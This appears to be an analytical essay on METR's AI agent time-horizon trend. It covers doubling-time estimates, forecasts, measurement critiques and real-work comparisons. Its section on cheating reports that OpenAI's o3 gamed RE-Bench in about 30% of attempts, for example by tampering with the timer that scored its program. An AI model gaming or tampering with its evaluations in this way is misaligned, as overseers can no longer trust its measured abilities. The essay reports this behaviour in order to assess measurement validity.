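Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.815. GPT-5 has a 66% chance of finishing a one-hour task on this curve, and a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour one. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 minute to 2 cuts the odds of success by the same proportion as going from 4 hours to 8, which is about 43% for GPT-5.

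Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so nine similar tasks count as three.

The human times include only successful attempts, which were 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR excluded the failures partly because its pay scheme encouraged people to quit early on tasks they might not finish. Excluding them probably makes the longest tasks, and therefore the best agents' horizons, look shorter than they are.

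### From horizons to a doubling time

METR then takes the models that were the best of their time, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

In this formula, t is the time since the starting date, h0 is the horizon at that date, and T is the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a T of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A rough check using only two models gives nearly the same answer, 193 days. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in 2,253 days.

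METR calculated the interval by drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculating the trend each time. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon but hardly changes the slope. Similarly, if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would halve and the doubling time T would stay the same. METR is therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times and reached a similar conclusion. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons changed much more.

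Errors in the doubling time, T, shift a forecast more than errors in the current horizon. In one example, METR starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and estimates when agents will reach 167 hours, a month of human work. That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, agents would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later than first estimated.

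An error changes T if it affects short and long tasks differently. METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' guesses of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. The guesses for easy repairs were probably too low. METR had people do four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" group, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating easy tasks lowers the horizons of weaker models most, because those models solve little else. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had 51 and 39. Only the early horizons were too low, so growth looked faster than it was.

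### METR's releases since March 2025

| Release and models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 6.8 months | 5.5 to 7.9 |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 6.5 months | None published |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | None published |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 |

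METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on 29 January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take. The long-run doubling time barely changed, but METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023, so the new tasks could hardly affect that part of the trend.

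For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old one. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. So part of the apparent speed-up between the March 2025 and January 2026 headline figures came from the change in tasks, but most of it came from fitting the trend from 2023 instead of 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, put the new pace at tenfold a year, up from the 3.3-fold implied by a seven-month doubling time. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

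Agents then began to get too good for the suite to measure. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. If the agent solves nearly everything, the curve might cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, together with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, so the figure is a lower bound and not a proper point on the trend.

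METR published a new set of longer tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9). If that pace continues, horizons will reach 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. METR's March 2025 extension of the seven-month trend did not reach 167 hours until mid-2029. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the new tasks are more open-ended and that agents remain weaker at those that need judgement.

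The new estimate is shorter than January's 4.3 months, but it falls within January's interval, and its own interval is wider. The two releases are therefore consistent with no change of pace during 2026. They are much harder to reconcile with a seven-month doubling time for recent models, because both intervals end well below seven months.

### From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6

How well would the seven-month trend have predicted the agents of early 2026? Nobody could have made this forecast when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because METR measured GPT-4's horizon and the doubling time only later. But the calculation shows how far a plausible extrapolation can miss. METR's two figures for GPT-4 are 5.4 and 3.5 minutes, so 5 minutes is a fair starting point. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 35 months later, which allows for five doublings:

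5 minutes × 2^(35/7) = 5 minutes × 32 = 160 minutes

Extrapolating at seven months per doubling gives a task length of about 2.7 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours, or 4.5 times as much. The extrapolation had agents reaching 12 hours only in May 2027, about 15 months too late.

Noise in the measurement of Opus 4.6 can't explain all of the miss, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about twice the prediction. Starting from 3.5 minutes makes the miss larger by lowering the prediction to 1.9 hours. Uncertainty in the doubling time explains more of it. A doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of METR's original interval, raises the prediction to about 7 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who had reported the full range would have been surprised by the result, but not absurdly wrong.

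Most of the gap opened in the last year. For February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 51 minutes, close to METR's measurement of 59. (Starting from 3.5 minutes, it gives 36, so in that case a smaller gap had already opened.) Over the following year the horizon grew about twelvefold, doubling about every three months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is only 5.3 hours, the doubling time for that year was under five months. A forecaster who started in February 2025 with the newest data and assumed a seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 3 hours, hardly better than someone starting from GPT-4.

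The November interval can be extended in the same way. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | 630 hours | 33,000 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 120 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 4.9 months | 5.5-fold | 66 hours | 360 hours |

The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of almost 10 after one year and about 90 after two. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the two-year forecasts range from about two months of human work to more than 16 years. That range is too wide to be of much use in predicting what agents will be able to do by then.

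The same uncertainty looks smaller when the forecast is a date. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, or between 8 and 20 months on the November interval, so the two bounds are about a year apart. At the middle rate, agents would reach 200 hours in late April 2027. METR's date of July 2027 is later because its trend line passes through roughly 7 hours in February 2026, below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 scored on the older tasks. All these ranges assume a constant doubling time and leave out the new shocks that Farmer and Lafond found in every technology they studied, so a realistic range is wider.

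### Why an exponential?

The forecast depends on the shape of the curve as well as its rate. When METR compared several shapes in March 2025, an exponential curve with only two parameters explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

A linear trend from GPT-2 to o3 rises by about 18 minutes a year, which would put the time horizon at about two hours in February 2026. It would also put the horizon at 18 minutes in early 2020, when the best models could barely manage tasks of a few seconds.

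A hyperbolic curve, in its simplest form h = c/(t* − t), goes to infinity at the date t*, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since o3's horizon is finite, t* must fall after o3, which came more than six years after GPT-2. The first doubling after GPT-2 would therefore have taken at least three years. GPT-3 reached about 9 seconds, more than four times GPT-2's horizon, within 15 months, so this simple curve doesn't fit. The idea behind it is still worth taking seriously because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI able to match experts at every task, however long, would by definition have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

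A logistic curve of the horizon over time grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. (This is not the logistic curve that METR fits to each agent's successes.) Early data can't reveal the ceiling. If horizons will level off at 120 hours, then when they reach 12 hours, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential with the same starting rate, which would have reached 13.3 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is much too wide for such a difference to show. METR rejected the logistic curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Those are good reasons not to fit a logistic curve, but they aren't evidence that horizons will keep growing without a ceiling.

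Another possibility is that growth is exponential but its rate has increased. METR noticed in its first paper that o3 was above the long-run line (p = 0.006), though it had too few recent models to say whether the slope had changed. It chose not to fit a curve with steadily accelerating growth, because such a curve includes the ordinary exponential as a special case and, with 12 models, would probably have fitted noise. The January 2026 estimates strengthen the case for some acceleration, because the doubling time is 196 days when the trend starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023, and 89 days when it starts in 2024. At these rates, agents would take about 25, 16 and 11 months, respectively, to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one.

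These figures fit exponential growth with a single change of pace around 2024 about as well as they fit continuous acceleration. Under continuous acceleration, one might have expected the November estimate to be below 2.9 months, and it was 3.6 months. This is slight evidence for a single change, but the tasks had also changed, and the interval includes much faster rates.

Doublings can differ in difficulty even if the doubling time is constant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for agents than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. For the next year or so, a forecaster probably does best to extend the rate since 2023 or 2024 and give a wide interval. Further ahead, the shape of the curve becomes as uncertain as its rate.

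### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. They look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. An agent with a short horizon could still run for days on an easy job. A long task, in METR's sense, is work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could solve them separately.

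The horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. It is based on the times of people who knew the subject but had never seen the particular project, much like a freelancer or a new employee. METR tested how much this matters with real repairs to its own code. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than hired contractors. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results matched what their horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times, but were worse than predicted when it used the maintainers'. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might therefore replace only an hour or two of work by someone who knows the project well.

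METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

The horizon also doesn't show whether an agent has overtaken people, even when it passes a working day. When METR applied the same method to its human testers, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although it had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low because so many testers gave up early. Comparing it with agents' horizons would imply that agents overtook skilled professionals in 2025, but hardly anyone who worked with both at the time would have agreed.

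The horizon doesn't measure what an agent costs to run. Price wasn't the obstacle for most of the models in the first paper, since more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have charged for the same task.

### Horizons outside software

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR applied the method to existing tests in other fields and reported similar exponential trends but very different horizons. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, which doubled every two to six months. On tests where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly; its horizon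 doubled about every 20 months.

These comparisons are rougher than the main measurements. Many of the tests had no human times, so METR estimated them, and *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that METR's estimates depend on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark. But differences of 40 to 100 times are too large to be explained by estimation error alone, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

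If horizons grow at the same rate in two fields, the field with the shorter horizon stays behind the other by a fixed amount of time. An agent whose horizon is 50 times shorter in one field than in software is 5.6 doublings behind there, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and more than three years if it doubles every seven months. If the slower field also has a longer doubling time, as self-driving did, the delay grows every year, and the trend in software can't be used to predict when agents will be useful in that field.

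## What the trend leaves out

Most objections to METR's chart concern how long a task agents can really do. A forecast of pace depends on how fast that length grows, and the chart can have the growth rate right even if it has the length wrong.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend, not how fast it rises. Even if every horizon METR has published were ten times too long, agents would reach any given length only 12 months later than the chart implies, at METR's November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

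An error that grows over time changes the slope. If horizons were right at the start of a period of D months but c times too long at the end, log2(c) of the doublings in that period never happened:

true doubling time = D / (D/T − log2(c))

At the measured doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 3.33 times in a year. If the newest horizons are twice as long as they should be, only 2.33 of those doublings are real, and the true doubling time is 5.1 months. If they are five times too long, the true doubling time is almost 12 months.

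In January, METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's list of the chart's limitations. Kwa did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and METR's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa considered the slope of the long-run trend the most important number.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for an agent by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method for scoring exams, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models passed which tasks. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to see how difficulty rises with human time.

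Tasks in METR's suite get harder for agents fairly steadily as they get longer, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where a typical 25-minute task is barely harder than a typical 3-minute one. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks that they had left out of the fit. Their curve was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons.

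Tasks of 3 and 25 minutes are about equally hard, so a small gain in ability carries a model from one to the other. The leading models spent most of 2023 and 2024 in roughly this range, from GPT-4 at about 4 minutes to o1 at 39. The tenfold rise in the time horizon over those two years is therefore evidence of less progress than the next tenfold rise, from half an hour to five hours. Extrapolating from those years to longer tasks would have overestimated later growth.

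METR's chart partly avoids the problem, more or less by accident. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR fits its straight line to a model's results at every task length, so the flat stretch has limited influence on it. METR seems to have been plotting something close to general ability at software tasks, labelled in minutes. The faster growth since 2024 also appears in the ability estimates, so the flat stretch can't have produced it.

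The starting point is less certain. Growth from GPT-4's horizon to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours took 35 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months if GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, or 5.4 months if it was 8. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with length for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty again rose slowly with length, horizons would grow quickly without much change in ability. If it rose steeply, they would stall.

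### Uncertain human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. In a March study of errors in these times (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than usual by the typical difference between testers, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%, and a 10% error would only turn 3.6 months into about 4. These errors therefore almost entirely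 affect how long the horizons are, rather than how fast they grow.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the trend, as with the SWE-bench estimates. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. If it did, the long tasks look too short, recent horizons are too short as well, and agents have improved faster than the chart shows. Another error could make progress look faster than it was. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent mistake in the estimated lengths of long tasks would distort the speed-up of 2025, and Barry thinks the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. The highest values in any noisy list tend to be ones with upward errors.

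### Too few long tasks

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original suite, although the leading models of 2025 had horizons in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. It solved none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were security puzzles, and the fitted curve came out at 59 minutes. Repeated runs help less than one might hope. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs were independent, so eight runs at one task are worth far fewer than eight tasks.

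shash42 also suspected that METR's S-shaped curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, including a deliberately silly one. Another commenter removed the shortest tasks and found that success fell with length at nearly the same rate as before, although length now explained only about half of the variation in success instead of 83%. The reply deals with the choice of curve but not with the shortage of tasks.

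The larger suite of January 2026 had no tasks over 30 hours, so the same shortage affected Opus 4.6. Barry recalculated the model's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. Its few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks.

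The next table shows this and other ways of treating the data. The last column gives the doubling time over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Every row uses a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the choice of treatment hardly affects models of its strength.

| Treatment of the data | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h | 3.3 months |
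| Every task under 15 minutes counts as passed | 9 h | 3.8 months |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 4.1 months |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.9 months |

These choices change the slope because they shorten the newest horizon and leave older ones unchanged. METR fits its trend through many models, so its official figure would change less than the last column does. Barry stresses that the correction for noise is also very rough. But nearly all the reasonable alternatives Barry tried shortened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Progress that year was probably somewhat slower than METR's standard figures imply, but still much faster than a doubling every seven months.

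The assumed shape of the trend matters more for long forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth models to the same data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Cheating and training for the test

An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the job. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at the RE-Bench research problems, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. METR counts such runs as failures when it finds them. Undetected cheating probably inflates the newest models' time horizons most, since weaker models are worse at finding loopholes, and this would make growth look too fast.

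Opus 4.6's scores raised a similar suspicion. Its horizon drops by 40% without the public tasks, and almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. It succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry judged the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is very good at this kind of optimisation problem in general.

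A company can also raise its models' scores without cheating, even if the models improve little at anything else. METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and shash42 noted that a company could buy or generate practice problems on the same topics. It might do so without METR in mind, because its customers want models that are good at programming and machine learning. Kwa added more generally that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

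If companies train on such tasks more heavily every year, scores rise faster than general ability, so the trend overstates how fast that ability improves. METR can point to similar exponential trends on tests in other fields. A critic quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, says those tests have the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and the leading companies train hard for all of them. The critic is right that agreement between such tests can't rule out an error they share. Evidence from work that nobody designed as a test would be more useful.

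### Work that a program can't score

Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, mistakes that can't be undone, and surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than length alone predicted, but they improved at about the same rate on both messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that the trend overstates how well agents would do real jobs at a given time, but gets their rate of improvement about right. However, the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

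Outside METR's suite, a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty, and a time horizon means very little if long tasks are no harder than short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and Kwa could not explain why. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that the time a task takes humans poorly predicted success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

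Even in software, passing the tests is only part of the job. In August 2025 METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. When METR's staff reviewed the code, they found none of it ready to use, mainly because of missing tests and documentation and poor code quality. METR later asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review agents' fixes for SWE-bench problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, though the agents had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human contributor would. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes this follow-up as cautionary.

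Suppose maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass the tests, regardless of task length. At the task length where an agent passes the tests half the time, maintainers would then accept its work a quarter of the time. The agent would have no 50% horizon by their standard, because they would reject half of even its shortest fixes. If the rejection rate stays the same from one model to the next, test scores still give the right growth rate for the 25% horizon. If newer models write cleaner code, usable work grows faster than the scores do.

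Judgement is harder still to score. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers find such skills hard to train by reinforcement learning, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a chosen direction was good.

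The same update contains some evidence of progress. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with staff finding no design useful, unless a design can be competent and still not worth running. Two verbal ratings a year apart show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. The measured pace therefore applies to verifiable tasks, and the growth rate for judgement is unknown.

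### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, uses work that nobody designed as a test to estimate how often agents finished tasks from OpenAI's researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows below are rough estimates made by drawing METR's kind of curve through those two points, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length on a logarithmic scale.

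| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, with an interval up to 4.9, so progress was only a little slower on OpenAI's own work than on METR's tasks. The horizons themselves were much shorter on OpenAI's work. Its agents of October 2026 had about the same horizon there as GPT-5 had on METR's tasks in August 2025.

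The 80% horizon hardly moved. This figure is less reliable because it extrapolates the curve far below the two-hour tasks it is based on. But the pattern would make sense if agents got better at long tasks but kept failing a fixed share of tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

Part of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegated, as OpenAI acknowledged. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If researchers moved a fifth of their requests from the second kind of work to the first, overall success would rise by about 11 percentage points even if the agents had not improved. A shift toward harder work, which people tend to delegate as their tools improve, could instead have hidden progress. Without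 success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, the five-month figure could be too high or too low.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet this definition and still fail most tasks that take four to eight hours, because finishing some very long jobs doesn't require it to be reliable on shorter ones. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement.

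### Naam's gap

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam used its figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compared benchmark horizons with real-work horizons for the same models, both at 80% success. He derived the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), converting it into a METR horizon. The research group Epoch AI produces the ECI by combining many benchmarks into a single score. For the real-work horizons, he used OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

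He also estimated that the best models of 1 September 2026 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. People who build benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, so they leave out the messy tasks of ordinary work.

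Naam responds to three objections to his argument, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The index has no units of time, so converting it to hours requires fitting a line through models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, then extending that line to models too capable for METR to measure. The result, 26.7 hours by September, looks high. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, so reaching 26.7 hours would take a doubling every six or seven weeks. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 4.4 hours. The conversion may therefore account for a factor of six, but 4.4 hours is still 22 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

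Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, say because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but offices don't screen them out. They have a large effect at high success rates. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curves, GPT-5's 94% horizon is between a fifth and a sixth of its 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the fraction is about a tenth. The 15% is only an illustration, but a share that size would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five to ten. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

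Naam's remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data he used. That could explain part of the gap between OpenAI's agents and the best models anywhere, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare like with like.

Whose working time is measured may matter as much as any of these. OpenAI's task lengths are for its own researchers, who know the code, while METR times outsiders. On METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a task that takes an insider twelve minutes could take an outsider one to three and a half hours. That comparison used only a handful of repairs, but a difference of this size, together with a modest share of impossible tasks, could explain a 33-fold gap without any mistake in METR's measurements.

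Even so, METR's chart is not a reliable forecast of what agents will do in an office. Naam is right that time horizons there are far shorter, and the reasons hardly matter to an employer. He also claims that the gap grows every month, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted. The table above supports this at 80% success, but at 50% the same data imply a doubling every five months, which would widen the gap only slowly. A fixed share of impossible tasks would produce this difference, because it would limit the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. The internal data are therefore better evidence about reliability than about a general slowdown, and they cover only seven months.

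### Developers with and without AI

METR has also measured whether AI saves people time. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

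This result conflicts less than many people thought with METR's chart, which then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour. A task that takes an outsider an hour might take someone who knows the project perhaps 3 to 12 minutes, and the tasks in the trial took these developers about two hours each. The AI could rarely do the whole task, and checking and correcting its work took more time than it saved. The trial is better evidence against trusting people's impressions of their own speed than against the chart. Such impressions made up much of the case for agents in 2023.

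METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools, according to its February 2026 progress report. Some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. This left the tasks where AI helped least. METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but both intervals included no effect, and the missing tasks probably made both figures too low.

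The direction of the change, from 19% slower to somewhat faster, fits the trend in horizons. But the change can't be turned into a rate of improvement, because the tools, the people and the choice of tasks all changed at once. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at the same time on different tasks. They could take longer on each task and still finish more in a day, so time per task had become a poor measure of productivity.

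## What could speed up or slow down the trend

Agents improve because developers use more computing power, find better algorithms, collect better training data and employ more researchers. METR's trend line will stay straight through 2027 only if these inputs, taken together, keep growing as fast as they have.

Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, defines its growth between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. A model that uses twice the compute, and algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase. Let C be training compute and A the efficiency of the algorithms, and suppose the time horizon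 h rises as some power k of their product:

h = c × (C × A)^k

The horizon then grows at k times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. Better training data counts towards A, because A is defined to include everything except raw compute. Research labour affects the horizon indirectly, by producing the improvements in A.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) puts past growth in training compute at three to four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. If compute grew 3.5-fold a year, the two together raised effective compute about 21-fold a year, with algorithms supplying 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 6.1. The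 slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

A change in the inputs to AI progress has already sped up the trend once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index, the ECI, to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. To foresee this, someone extending the trend in early 2024 would have needed to know about a training method that had hardly been used yet.

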